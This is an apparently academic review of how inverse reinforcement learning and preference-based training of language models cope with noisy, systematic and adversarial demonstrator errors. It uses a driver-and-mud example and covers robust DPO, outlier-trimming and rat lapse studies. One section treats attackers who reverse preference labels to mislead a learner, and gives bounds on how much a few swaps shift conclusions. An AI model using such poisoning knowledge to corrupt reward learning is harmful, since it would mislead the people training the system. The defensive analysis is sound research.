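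The crossing has an average reliability of 0.08 under A and 0.42 under B, so this model, like the mixture, discounts the crossing much more if the driver hates mud. But a detour has an average reliability of only 0.67 under A, slightly above the prior average of 0.61, because when the gap is 8, taking the better road is almost as likely at a reliability of 0.6 as at 1. Under the mixture, the same detour has a rational-component weight of 0.97. Continuous reliability can therefore weaken the evidence from ordinary choices as well as bad ones, unless the prior is concentrated close to 1.

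The number of choices that share a reliability also matters. For the grid-world experiments, Zheng and colleagues gave each trajectory a single alpha, to make noisy trajectories easier to detect. If all 30 of the driver's trips share one alpha, the best-fitting value under A is 0.42, the value that predicts a crossing rate of 1 in 30. With that alpha, the driver picks the better of two roads only 60 per cent of the time when the gap is 1, compared with 73 per cent at full reliability. One slip then makes all the other choices in the trajectory less informative, much as lowering beta for the whole record does.

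### The grid-world experiments

The first experiments used grid worlds of various sizes, in which the agent tries to reach an exit at the lowest total cost. Zheng and colleagues drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 100 and simulated demonstrators with known reliabilities. For a random 10 per cent of the trajectories, the reliabilities came from a Beta(10, 90) distribution, which has a mean of 0.1. The rest came from Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.9.

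They compared three methods: their own, the same model with a Gaussian prior on gamma, and the plain Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir. There were four measures:

- the mean squared error of the estimated rewards;
- how well the estimated rewards ranked the actions in each state;
- the ratio of the average inferred reliability of good trajectories to that of bad ones;
- the area under the curve (AUC) for detecting bad trajectories, which is the probability that a random good trajectory gets a higher reliability than a random bad one.

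Plain Bayesian IRL infers no reliabilities, so the last two measures instead used the average probability it gave to each trajectory's actions. The Laplace version did best on all four measures. The Gaussian version also separated bad trajectories from good ones, but less well.

These results show that the algorithm can recover the rewards when demonstrators behave exactly as its likelihood assumes, with each trajectory following a Boltzmann policy that has its own constant reliability. None of the simulated demonstrators pursues a different goal or has wrong beliefs about the costs, although Zheng and colleagues use dishonest and inexperienced taxi drivers to motivate the method. The bad trajectories are also not random, since a demonstrator with a reliability of 0.1 still picks the better of two actions 88 per cent of the time when their values differ by 20.

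The distribution of reliabilities, by contrast, does not match the Laplace prior. Both beta distributions have a standard deviation of 0.03, so almost no simulated trajectory had a reliability between 0.2 and 0.8. With a rate of 1.22, the prior gives that range a probability of 35 per cent. The two separate groups in the data look more like a two-component mixture, which Zheng and colleagues did not test. Their experiments therefore support modelling reliability, but give no reason to prefer a continuous reliability to a binary one.

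The comparison between the two priors may also unfairly favour the Laplace prior. Zheng and colleagues describe carefully tuning its two constants, but they set the Gaussian's variance by matching the Laplace density at zero. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.65 would assign a probability of about 0.5 per cent to an error with a gap of 1,000, roughly a hundred times as much as the Gaussian in the table. Some of the difference in performance could come from the Gaussian's narrowness rather than the shape of its tails.

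### Taxis in Shenzhen

The second test used real taxi routes in Shenzhen to estimate the cost that drivers attach to each road segment. The data contained more than 3,000 trajectories in an area of about 500 segments. About 10 per cent of the training trajectories were anomalous, either because the taxi had no passenger or because human labellers had marked an obvious detour. Zheng and colleagues held out 15 per cent of the data for testing and excluded empty taxis from it, so the test measured how well a method predicted ordinary trips after learning from contaminated ones.

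They scored each held-out trip by the negative logarithm of the average probability that the model gave to the trip's actions. With the Laplace prior, the scores clustered around 0.04, or an average probability of about 96 per cent. The other two methods did worse. This comparison is more informative than the 96 per cent, because every model predicts the next segment with certainty wherever a road has only one exit. The true road costs are unknown, so this test cannot show whether the estimated costs were right.

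The Laplace version was also better at detecting empty taxis in training sets from four different days. When Zheng and colleagues varied c² from 0.5 to 4 to test sensitivity, detection changed little but could get worse towards the upper end. Under the mixture's definition of the rate, priors in this range put between 34 and 5 per cent of reliabilities below 0.1. Zheng and colleagues report this test only for detection, so it does not show how much the road costs depend on the prior.

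Drivers of the empty taxis were looking for passengers, so many of these "noisy" trips were purposeful behaviour with a different reward function. The model treats the end of each trip as the driver's destination, but an empty taxi may end up somewhere its driver never planned to go. Such trips probably look very inefficient, which would make them easier to detect than a tired driver's mistakes. The test shows that the method can remove trips made for another purpose, which is useful when the records do not say whether a taxi had a passenger. It is weaker evidence that the method can handle occasional mistakes by drivers who share the goal.

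### One reliability for all the data

In the same year, Choi and Kim published a different solution, a hierarchical model that treats beta as unknown and gives it a gamma prior, but all demonstrations share the same value. The model also puts a prior on the mean and spread of the rewards, so the data can correct a badly chosen reward prior. A gradient method then finds the most probable combination of rewards and beta.

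In grid worlds with optimal demonstrators, the hierarchical model clearly outperformed Bayesian IRL with beta fixed at 1, partly because it estimated a much higher beta. It also did best when the demonstrators chose at random among all actions within a fixed distance of the best one. When they planned only a few steps ahead, it beat fixed-beta Bayesian IRL and matched maximum-entropy IRL, a leading non-Bayesian method. On 1,861 taxi trips in San Francisco, it predicted both turns and routes more accurately than the alternatives. The simulated demonstrators were consistently a little imperfect, so the experiments do not test demonstrators who make a few severe errors among many good choices.

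Fitting the driver's record with a single shared beta, under Choi and Kim's prior, gives a best value of 0.41 under hypothesis A and 1.47 under hypothesis B. Comparing these two fits favors A by about 3 to 1. But both hypotheses can reproduce a crossing rate of 1 in 30 when beta is free, so A's advantage comes entirely from the prior, which gives more weight to small values of beta. Distinguishing A from B would require choices at other forks, which the same beta would also have to fit.

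### Later work

More recent methods attach reliability to other units. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each demonstrator a precision, which works like beta, and a bias, which is the difference between the reward the demonstrator pursues and the true one. The shared reward estimate weights each demonstrator's data by their precision, so careless demonstrators count for less. To use this method, the analyst has to know who produced each demonstration.

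In grid worlds with five imperfect demonstrators, the policies learned this way earned on average 30 per cent more reward than those from maximum-entropy IRL. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators acted precisely on a biased reward, which suggests that estimating each demonstrator's precision alone would not have been enough. Because the model could fit the data with no shared reward and a separate bias for each person, the method has to penalise large biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that it recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL, and they did not compare it with Zheng and colleagues' method.

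Estimating reliability together with rewards also requires a fixed scale, because choices depend only on the product of the two. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) set the scale in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by restricting the reward weights to vectors of length one. Zheng and colleagues instead cap alpha at 1, so that demonstrations close to full reliability determine the scale.

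Bobu and colleagues also show that even a careful demonstration can get a low reliability. Their robot arm learned to carry a cup from demonstrations, and its possible objectives covered speed, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect demonstration of staying close to the table led to the right objective and a high beta. A person's less steady demonstration led to the same objective with a lower beta. When a simulated demonstrator perfectly avoided a person's body, which was not among the robot's three features, the inferred beta dropped to its lowest values and the posterior spread over all objectives. Ignoring the demonstration is safe whether the demonstrator was careless or the model lacks a feature, but only a missing feature gives the engineer a reason to change the model.

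*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lets a demonstration's reliability vary by feature. If a person's first demonstrations seem to neglect a feature, such as the distance to an obstacle, the robot asks for new ones that target it. The model then assigns the first set a low rationality for that feature and a high one for the others. This preserves the useful information in a demonstration, whereas a single reliability would discount all of it.

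The specific method of Zheng and colleagues has had less influence. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, mention it only in a list of ways to reduce computation in Bayesian IRL. Perdikis (2023), in the thesis *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, simulated sparse noise but tested maximum-entropy IRL on it rather than Zheng and colleagues' algorithm. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

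*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves estimating even a single beta from demonstrations to future work. In its grid-world tests with few demonstrations, the method worked better when the assumed demonstrator was less rational than the true one, which is consistent with the advice of Ghosal and colleagues to err toward a low beta.

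## When errors are systematic, clustered or deliberate

The uniform mixture treats errors as independent and equally likely to be any action, but real errors often have a common cause. Suppose the driver hates mud, as in hypothesis A, but cannot see how deep it is after dark. In 100 trips, 20 of them at night, the driver crosses the mud ten times, always at night. With epsilon at 0.05, each crossing favours B by only 5.5 to 1, but the ten together outweigh the 90 detours, and the whole record favours B by about 360 to 1. The evidence balances when crossings make up 6.8 per cent of trips. Here they make up 10 per cent, so a longer record of the same kind would strengthen the wrong conclusion. If the gap is fitted to the record instead of fixed, the best value is about 2.5, although the true gap is 8.

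Estimating epsilon doesn't solve this. At this fork alone, an epsilon of 0.20 and a very large gap would explain the crossings. But if the driver rarely errs at other forks, an epsilon estimated from all the forks stays low, and the model fits the remaining crossings with a weak dislike of mud.

### Errors with a reason

Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model misspecified if no parameter setting reproduces the true distribution of the data. The fitted values of hidden quantities can then be wrong even when the model predicts the observed data well. His example is a model of drink purchases that leaves out the weather. Fitting it may attribute switches between drinks to another variable that varies with temperature, make the estimates of people's preferences less certain, or move the estimated values of the drinks closer together so that noise can explain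 the switches. The last effect also shrinks the driver's gap.

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans work through an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Working reduces her utility by 1 unit, finishing earns an unknown reward, and each day of delay lowers that reward slightly. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Alice cares about the task but waits until the last day to do it. The learner uses a softmax model and infers both the reward and the noise level.

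After Alice has waited six days, the model is very confident that the task is worth less to her than the effort. When she does it, the estimated reward returns to roughly its prior value, because the model can explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. Learning the noise level corrects the false conclusion, but by then the model has learned almost nothing from nine days of data. A second model, which also allows for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and rewards), never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the task.

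The uniform mixture would not have prevented the mistake. With epsilon at 0.05 and contamination drawn independently each day, six days of waiting can favour "Alice does not care" by up to 39^6 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Using a single draw for all six days lowers the limit to about 1,200 to 1, which is still enough for near certainty.

Missing information can cause the same kind of repeated error. If the learner assumes that someone knew a café's opening hours, a person who walks there after it has closed appears to want a walk. They may make the same trip every week until they learn the hours. More data does not always help, even when it comes from many different situations. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many hypothetical situations, so behaviour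 alone can't show that he smokes because of addiction.

Long plans also make the inference fragile. If a person does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that they enjoy boring work correctly predicts the first 99 days. Under the mixture with two actions and epsilon at 0.05, the last day can lower that theory's odds relative to the correct theory by a factor of at most 39. The correct theory loses this advantage if a small flaw makes it assign each of the first 99 days a probability about 4 per cent lower than the rival theory does.

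Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred quantity by how well it predicts behaviour in many different settings. The analyst could fit the driver's reward to daytime trips and test it on night trips. With a gap of 8 and epsilon at 0.05, the model predicts about one crossing in 40 trips, so ten crossings in 20 night trips would show that the errors are not random.

### Which errors leave the best policy unchanged

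In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which kinds of demonstrator a Boltzmann learner can tolerate. They assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and a learner that finds a reward function reproducing the observed behaviour exactly. The learned reward then always has the same optimal policies as the true one if and only if, in every state, the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often.

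A demonstrator who follows the uniform mixture meets both conditions. The driver who misjudges the mud at night also meets them if the model ignores the time of day, because the detour remains the more common choice. Given enough data, even a plain Boltzmann learner will therefore conclude that the detour is better. Random choices make the learner underestimate the gap, but they do not reverse its sign. Alice fails the second condition because she usually waits when she should work.

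A second theorem makes the stricter requirement that the learned reward rank all policies correctly, including poor ones. Under this requirement, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong beta. Random choices break the ranking because they shrink large estimated gaps more than small ones. Suppose a driver meets three forks equally often, one with a gap of 8 and two with gaps of 3. Always choosing wrongly at the first fork loses 8 units in total, while always doing so at the other two loses 6. If 5 per cent of the driver's choices are random, a plain Boltzmann learner with beta = 1 estimates the gaps at 3.65, 2.59 and 2.59. It therefore ranks the two small errors together as worse than the large one, so a vehicle that had to choose between them would take the larger loss.

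A mixture with the correct epsilon recovers the right ranking even if its beta is wrong. The three forks show that a wrong epsilon can prevent this, since the plain Boltzmann model is a mixture with epsilon set to zero. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also finds that a learner that assumes strict optimality tolerates no misspecification. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later restated these results.

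### Small errors in the model of the demonstrator

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards instead of asking whether they have the same optimal policies. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate then ask whether the error in the learned reward stays small when the demonstrator's policy changes slightly.

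Their answer is no for any model in which action probabilities change continuously with the reward. The theorem assumes that the candidates include every reward function of some fixed size, and that the distance between policies behaves roughly like Euclidean distance. It covers both the Boltzmann model and the uniform mixture, since both are continuous.

Near-indifference is one source of the problem. With a gap of 0.01, a driver who prefers the detour takes it on 50.25 per cent of trips, and a driver who prefers the track by the same amount takes the detour on 49.75 per cent. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their rewards count as opposites because the distance does not depend on how strong a preference is. Adding random choices brings the two percentages closer together. This is a worst case over all reward functions, and an analyst choosing only between A and B does not face it.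 Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward remains among them.

Two further theorems concern a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities. However small the mistake, the learned reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, a distance Skalse and Abate consider very large. The theorems cover models whose predicted behaviour stays the same under certain changes to the reward that never affect the ranking of policies. The uniform mixture inherits this property from the Boltzmann model, so if the driver wrongly believes that the mud dries within an hour, adding epsilon / K to every action's probability does not restore a guarantee.

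Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They first prove a negative result for continuous actions: for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, a demonstrator can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause the learned reward to be badly wrong. Their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions. In their example, the probability density is a billion times higher in a narrow interval around the only recorded action whenever the reward parameter is close to zero. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

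Their positive theorem bounds the expected squared error of the reward parameters:

expected squared error ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between demonstrator and model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The theorem assumes that a single reward function fits best. It also requires that, for both the demonstrator and the model, the log-probability of every action curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change.

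The uniform mixture fails this last condition because its log-likelihood has nearly flat regions. The plain Boltzmann model can meet it, but only with a very small c. If the value gap is the only unknown and can be as large as 8, c is at most 0.0003, and the divergence is multiplied by about 6,000. The theorem is a reason to improve models of human behaviour, but it gives little idea of how large the error will be in a particular case. Skalse and Abate also object that in most real problems several reward functions fit the data equally well.

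### Tests by type of noise

Perdikis compared three kinds of noise in a grid of 25 squares, where an agent moves from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. For each setting, he simulated 200 demonstrations, fitted a reward with maximum-entropy IRL and checked whether an agent that planned with that reward reached the goal. He repeated this 100 times. The method's likelihood had no random component, so the results show how well a learner copes without that protection.

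| Type of noise | How Perdikis produced it | Failures to reach the goal in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Each action is random with probability p | None below p = 0.7, 2 at 0.7, 17 at 0.8 |
| Bias | Fixed changes to the policy, shared by all demonstrations | Some already at p = 0.05 |
| Sparse noise | A share of the demonstrations is bad, with half of their actions wrong | None, even with 80% bad demonstrations |

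The first and third results fit the condition that the optimal action should be the most common one. When the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random among four actions 70 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the one optimal action, it takes the optimal action 47.5 per cent of the time and each of the others 17.5 per cent. In the sparse-noise test, even the bad demonstrations follow the optimal policy on half their steps.

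The biased demonstrations did more damage because their errors did not average out. To produce them, Perdikis took each state-action pair and, with probability p, set the action's probability to 1/4, then rescaled the probabilities in each state to sum to 1. At p = 0.05 this changes about five of the 100 pairs, and all 200 demonstrations share the changes. The optimal action never becomes less likely than a wrong one, so the theorem for Boltzmann learners does not explain the failures. Maximum-entropy IRL fits rewards to match how often the demonstrator visits each square, so repeated detours through the same squares probably made those squares look rewarding.

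The size of the reward error did not predict behaviour well. The biased demonstrations changed the recovered rewards by at most about 35 per cent, compared with about 120 per cent for random actions. Reaching the goal was also an easy test, because the grid had no obstacles or penalties. Perdikis warns that more severe errors in the bad demonstrations might have changed the result for sparse noise.

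Hong and colleagues tested the effect of systematic errors. In small grid worlds, their simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often a move would go wrong or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, some simulated players misjudged the effect of their engines and others had not finished learning. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the difference between the demonstrator and the assumed model.

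Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a version of the game with discrete actions. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then used mixtures of this policy and a near-optimal one as the assumed model. The inferred reward improved as the imitation policy's share increased. These mixtures have the same form as Huber's contamination model, with observed human behaviour in place of the uniform distribution. A good result was guaranteed when the model and the demonstrator were identical, but there was also no sudden failure at the mixtures in between.

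Uniformly random labels, by contrast, mainly reduce the information per label if the model allows for them, and collecting more data still helps unless every label is random. When two options have nearly equal value, a random share of epsilon multiplies the information in each label by (1 − epsilon)². For the same precision, the analyst needs about 1.8 times as many labels when a quarter are random, 4 times as many when half are, and 16 times as many when three quarters are.

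### Two corrections for the same flips

Researchers who train language models on human comparisons face similar errors and have developed other corrections. Some researchers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the reward is implicit in the probabilities that the language model gives to its answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model.

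Let d be the reward of the answer labelled as better minus the reward of the other one, and let sigma(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The usual loss is loss(d) = −log sigma(d). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is reversed with a known probability f below one half. They replace the usual loss with

[(1 − f) × loss(d) − f × loss(−d)] / (1 − 2f)

Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the usual loss on the true label, so the correction is unbiased. The uniform mixture with epsilon = 2f describes the same noise, and at a single fork the two corrections give the same estimate. With f = 0.025, the driver's 29 detours and one crossing give a best-fitting gap of 4.7 under both.

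They treat a strongly contradicted label very differently. Since loss(−d) = loss(d) + d, the debiased loss simplifies to

loss(d) − [f / (1 − 2f)] × d

Its pull, the rate at which the loss falls as d increases, is

sigma(−d) + f / (1 − 2f)

The debiased loss therefore adds the same constant to every label's pull. When the current rewards strongly contradict a label, d is far below zero and sigma(−d) approaches 1. The pull then approaches (1 − f) / (1 − 2f), which is at least 1. When f is 0.025, this limit is 1.026, slightly above the limit of 1 without correction.

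Under the mixture, the pull is

(1 − 2f) × sigma(d) × sigma(−d) / [(1 − 2f) × sigma(d) + f]

When d is far below zero, sigma(d) is close to exp(d), so the pull is approximately [(1 − 2f) / f] × exp(d), which approaches zero as d decreases.

The debiased loss responds more strongly to errors, but it offsets this by also responding more strongly to agreement. If we treat exp(−loss) as a likelihood, one crossing favours B by about 420 to 1, compared with 355 to 1 without the correction. But each detour now favours A by 1.33 to 1 instead of 1.135 to 1, so the whole record favours A by about 9 to 1. If the gap under A is 24 instead of 8, the record favours B by about 7 to 1. The correction removes the bias averaged over many flips, but it does not limit the effect of any single flip.

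The debiased loss can also cause problems when the reward difference d already agrees with the label. Its pull never falls below f / (1 − 2f) as d increases, so the debiased loss keeps falling without limit. If each comparison appears only once, training can keep enlarging these differences unless a penalty or early stopping prevents it. The mixture's loss, by contrast, cannot fall below −log(1 − f).

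*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) introduced Hölder-DPO to give DPO a redescending loss. The mixture that Christiano and colleagues used for reward models in 2017 already had a redescending loss as a function of the reward difference.

### Graded ratings

Many datasets record how much better one answer is, for example "slightly better" or "significantly better", and training on these ratings can increase the harm a careless rater does. One method that Afsharrad and colleagues describe multiplies the usual loss by 3 for the strongest rating, which triples the maximum pull of a wrong label. Another replaces the strongest rating with a probability of 0.95, which lowers the maximum only slightly, from 1 to 0.95.

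Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate thresholds that divide the range of reward differences into one interval for each rating. One version uses these thresholds to calculate a probability for each rating. The pull of a wrong "significantly better" then levels off at 1, as in the Bradley–Terry model. This version is a likelihood, so an analyst can mix it with uniformly random ratings. With four strengths in each direction and a tie, there are nine ratings, and at an epsilon of 0.05 one rating can shift the odds by a factor of at most 172. The other version adds up penalties for missed thresholds and gives no probabilities, so an analyst can't simply add epsilon / 9 to it.

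### Outlier terms and trimming

Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own correction. They add an unknown amount delta to the reward difference d and charge a penalty in proportion to its size:

loss(d + delta) + lambda × |delta|

Here lambda sets how heavily corrections are penalized. Most values of delta stay at zero, and the nonzero ones mark labels that the reward cannot explain. For a given d, a label is corrected only if its influence would otherwise exceed lambda, and the correction reduces that influence to exactly lambda. Huber's estimator caps influence in the same way. A strongly contradicted label always keeps some influence, so the odds still grow without limit as the gap increases.

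Their guarantee requires the number of bad labels to grow more slowly than the total number of labels, so that the share of bad labels shrinks towards zero. A driver who makes mistakes on a constant 5 per cent of trips does not meet this condition.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2024) uses a trimmed likelihood, which leaves out a fixed share of the comparisons, the ones that fit worst under each candidate reward. The table compares the corrections on the driver's 29 detours and one crossing, again with exp(−loss) as the likelihood. The outlier term uses a lambda of 0.5, and the trimmed version leaves out one trip.

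| Correction | Pull of the crossing at gap 8 | Odds if the gap under A is 8 | Odds if the gap under A is 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 9.0 to 1 for B | 80 million to 1 for B |
| Debiased loss, f = 0.025 | 1.03 | 9.2 to 1 for A | 7.3 to 1 for B |
| Outlier term | 0.50 | 2.0 to 1 for A | 1,500 to 1 for B |
| Trimming | 0 | 39 to 1 for A | 40 to 1 for A |
| Uniform mixture, epsilon = 0.05 | 0.013 | 6.5 to 1 for A | 6.5 to 1 for A |

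Trimming does best here because the analyst left out exactly as many trips as there were errors. If there are three crossings and the analyst leaves out only one trip, the trimmed likelihood favours B by about 4,100 to 1, compared with 5.9 to 1 under the mixture. The mixture has no fixed limit on the number of errors it can absorb, so its protection weakens more gradually.

### Deliberate corruption

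An attacker chooses errors to mislead the learner rather than making them at random. Mandal and colleagues allow an attacker to corrupt a fixed share of the comparisons by reversing labels or changing the recorded behaviour. They guarantee a policy close to the best one, and how close depends on the corrupted share and on how well the data cover the relevant behaviour.

Other defences assume that the attacker has a budget of at most m reversed labels. The mixture gives a simple guarantee under such a budget. Swapping one of the driver's choices changes the odds by a factor of at most 1,521, so m swaps change them by a factor of at most 1,521^m. This bound is very loose because it holds for every pair of rewards. For hypotheses A and B, replacing one ordinary detour with a crossing changes the odds by a factor of only 6.2. A clean record of 30 detours favours A by 40 to 1, so A remains favoured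 after any two replacements but not after three.

### Errors that depend on the situation

The error rate can also vary from one example to the next. If each example can have any rate, the choices no longer determine the reward, because any choice that doesn't fit a given reward can be treated as an error. The rate therefore has to depend on something the analyst observes, such as who the rater is, how long they took to answer or how well lit the road was.

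The analyst could estimate separate random-choice rates for the driver's day and night trips. In the 100 trips, the driver crosses the mud on 10 of the 20 night trips and none of the 80 day trips. If night choices are completely random, they favour neither hypothesis. The 80 daytime detours, with epsilon still at 0.05, favour A by about 19,000 to 1. With a single rate for all trips, the same record favoured B by about 360 to 1.

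This reversal holds only if night choices contain no information about preferences. If the detour is unlit and the driver avoids it after dark for safety, the ten crossings are deliberate, and assigning a high error rate to night trips hides the reason for them. The analyst could tell the two cases apart by looking at night trips where the detour is lit, or at other forks where the driver chooses in the dark.

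## When the discounted choice carried information

Suppose a parcel lies in the mud on one of the driver's 30 trips, and the driver crosses the mud only on that trip. The driver may have missed the turn or may have wanted the parcel. The uniform mixture discounts the crossing either way, because the rational-component weight depends only on how probable the choice is under the reward functions being compared. Under hypothesis A, that weight is 0.013.

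Under a further hypothesis, C, the driver hates mud as much as under A but values the parcel at 16, so crossing is better by 8 at this fork. C has a prior probability of 1 per cent and A has the other 99. With two actions and epsilon at 0.05, the odds bound is 39, so one crossing can raise the probability of C to at most 28 per cent. A second crossing for a parcel can raise it to 94 per cent. Under the plain Boltzmann likelihood, a single crossing already raises it to 97 per cent, and a larger gap would bring it arbitrarily close to certainty.

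The mixture's lower figure is correct if its assumptions are. Of 10,000 drivers, 100 value the parcel, and about 97 of them cross. Of the other 9,900, about 250 cross, nearly all by accident. So 28 per cent of the drivers who cross want the parcel. If drivers chose at random a tenth as often, about 28 of the 9,900 would cross, and the correct figure would be 78 per cent. An analyst who sets epsilon too high therefore discounts choices that reflect real preferences as well as accidental ones.

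The loss is greater when nobody thought of parcels. C then has a prior of zero, so its posterior stays at zero however many crossings are observed. After three crossings in 30 trips, the mixture favours B, the hypothesis that the driver only moderately dislikes mud. A vehicle that plans with B will drive through mud even when it carries no parcel.

### Preferences that show in few states

A defender of the mixture can reply that the bound delays a conclusion but does not prevent it. The table shows the highest probability C can reach from a starting value of 1 per cent if the driver crosses every time a parcel lies in the mud.

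| Random-choice rate | One crossing | Two crossings | Three crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | 16% | 78% | 98.6% |
| 0.20 | 8% | 45% | 88% |

The second crossing also raises the probability that the first was deliberate. Averaged over A and C, that probability is about 28 per cent after one crossing, and after two it is about 91 per cent for each crossing. The analyst does not have to correct anything, as long as the discounted choice is still in the data.

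This reply fails for a state that occurs only once. If no parcel ever lies in the mud again, C stays at 28 per cent, however many ordinary trips follow. Whether the driver's other choices can change that figure then depends on how the analyst describes rewards. If each state has its own reward, nothing the driver does elsewhere is evidence about this parcel, but if "parcel" is a feature that many states share, a detour to fetch one from a farm track counts as further evidence.

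Suppose the driver makes 200 trips and crosses on ten of them, each time for a different object that appears only once. If each object has its own hypothesis with a prior probability of 1 per cent, no hypothesis can rise above 28 per cent. Estimating epsilon from the record lowers that ceiling to 16 per cent, because ten crossings in 200 trips give an estimate of about 0.10. All ten crossings could support a single hypothesis that the driver picks up useful objects.

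The mixture is most likely to discount evidence of rare preferences with high stakes. People usually infer from a large sacrifice that someone wanted the result very much, and the Boltzmann likelihood supports the same inference. If crossing lowers the reward by 3 without the parcel and raises it by 3 with it, one crossing favours the parcel hypothesis by 20 to 1 under the Boltzmann likelihood. If both figures are 24, it does so by 26 billion to 1. Under the mixture the two ratios are 13 to 1 and 39 to 1, so the larger sacrifice only triples the ratio. If a driver once swerves into a ditch to avoid a child, the mixture would treat the swerve as a slip, because it is a terrible action under any reward function that covers only speed, comfort and damage to the car.

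### Errors that follow the reward

Experiments with rats provide evidence that apparent lapses can depend on rewards. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, rats judged whether a one-second series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 events per second. They chose the right port for fast and the left for slow, and a correct choice earned 24 microlitres of water. Over 347,537 trials with 17 rats, the total lapse rate, which equals epsilon if lapses are guesses, averaged 0.21 for clicks alone, 0.17 for flashes alone and 0.06 for both together. Motor errors should be equally likely in all three conditions, so they alone should not produce these differences.

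To check whether the rats simply paid more attention when clicks and flashes came together, the researchers mixed in trials on which the flashes always came at an uninformative 12 per second. The rats lapsed more often on these trials, even though they could not tell them from the others without attending to them.

The researchers then changed the reward for one kind of series and left the other alone.

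| Change for fast series | Rats and trials | Lapses on fast series | Lapses on slow series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice earns 36 microlitres | 3 rats, 6,976 trials | Fewer | No change |
| Correct choice earns 16 microlitres | 3 rats, 11,164 trials | More | No change |
| Wrong choice earns water half the time | 5 rats, 34,292 trials | More | No change |

Inattention does not explain this pattern. A rat that misses the series does not know whether it was fast or slow, so a change in reward should shift its guesses on both kinds of trial. A fixed rate of slips should not change with reward. The rats also did not simply favour the port with the larger reward. On 6 per cent of trials in the reward-size tests, a light showed which port had water, and the rats chose correctly about 99 per cent of the time on these trials, whatever the reward sizes.

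The researchers attribute these errors to exploration. A rat that is still unsure how much reward each action yields sometimes tries the one that looks worse. Their model is a softmax with no separate component for random choices. Its beta falls as uncertainty about the action values grows, and because the water at stake limits the value gap, some errors remain even on the easiest trials. An analyst who fitted a uniform mixture to these rats' choices would attribute such errors to a component that contains no information about reward, although the frequency of the errors depends on reward.

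The parcel example is only partly analogous to the rat's errors. A single crossing for a parcel is direct evidence of what the driver wants, but a rat that explores the left port may not prefer it. Only the frequency of the rat's errors over thousands of trials is evidence about the rewards.

In the published reviews of *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, the reviewers objected that the exploration model fitted clearly better in only three of five rats in the test with uninformative flashes. The researchers answered that the other two rats hardly lapsed, so there was little for either model to explain. The reviewers also proposed that rats pay more attention when rewards are higher on average. This could explain the results of changing reward size, but only if two effects happened to cancel out on slow series. It fails in the third test, where the rats lapsed more even though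 they earned water more often and should therefore have lapsed less.

It was also unclear why well-trained rats would explore a task that never changes. The researchers suggested that rats may assume rewards drift over time, but had only preliminary data to support this. They accepted that with two options, a single exploratory choice looks the same as an inattentive one.

### Rival accounts of lapses

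Other researchers explain lapses by their timing. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, studied 37 mice that turned a wheel to show which side of a screen a pattern appeared on. Their model gives each mouse several hidden modes, and the mode on each trial depends on the mode on the previous one. The usual lapse model is the special case in which the mode doesn't depend on the previous trial.

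Three modes described most mice well. In one, the mouse followed the pattern closely, and in the other two it strongly favoured left or right. A typical mouse stayed in the first mode for 24 trials and in a biased mode for 12 or 13. By contrast, independent lapses at a rate of 20 per cent would come in runs averaging 1.25 trials. The three-mode model predicted held-out choices better than the usual lapse model for every mouse, and a version with two or three modes did so for 24 of 27 people in another task.

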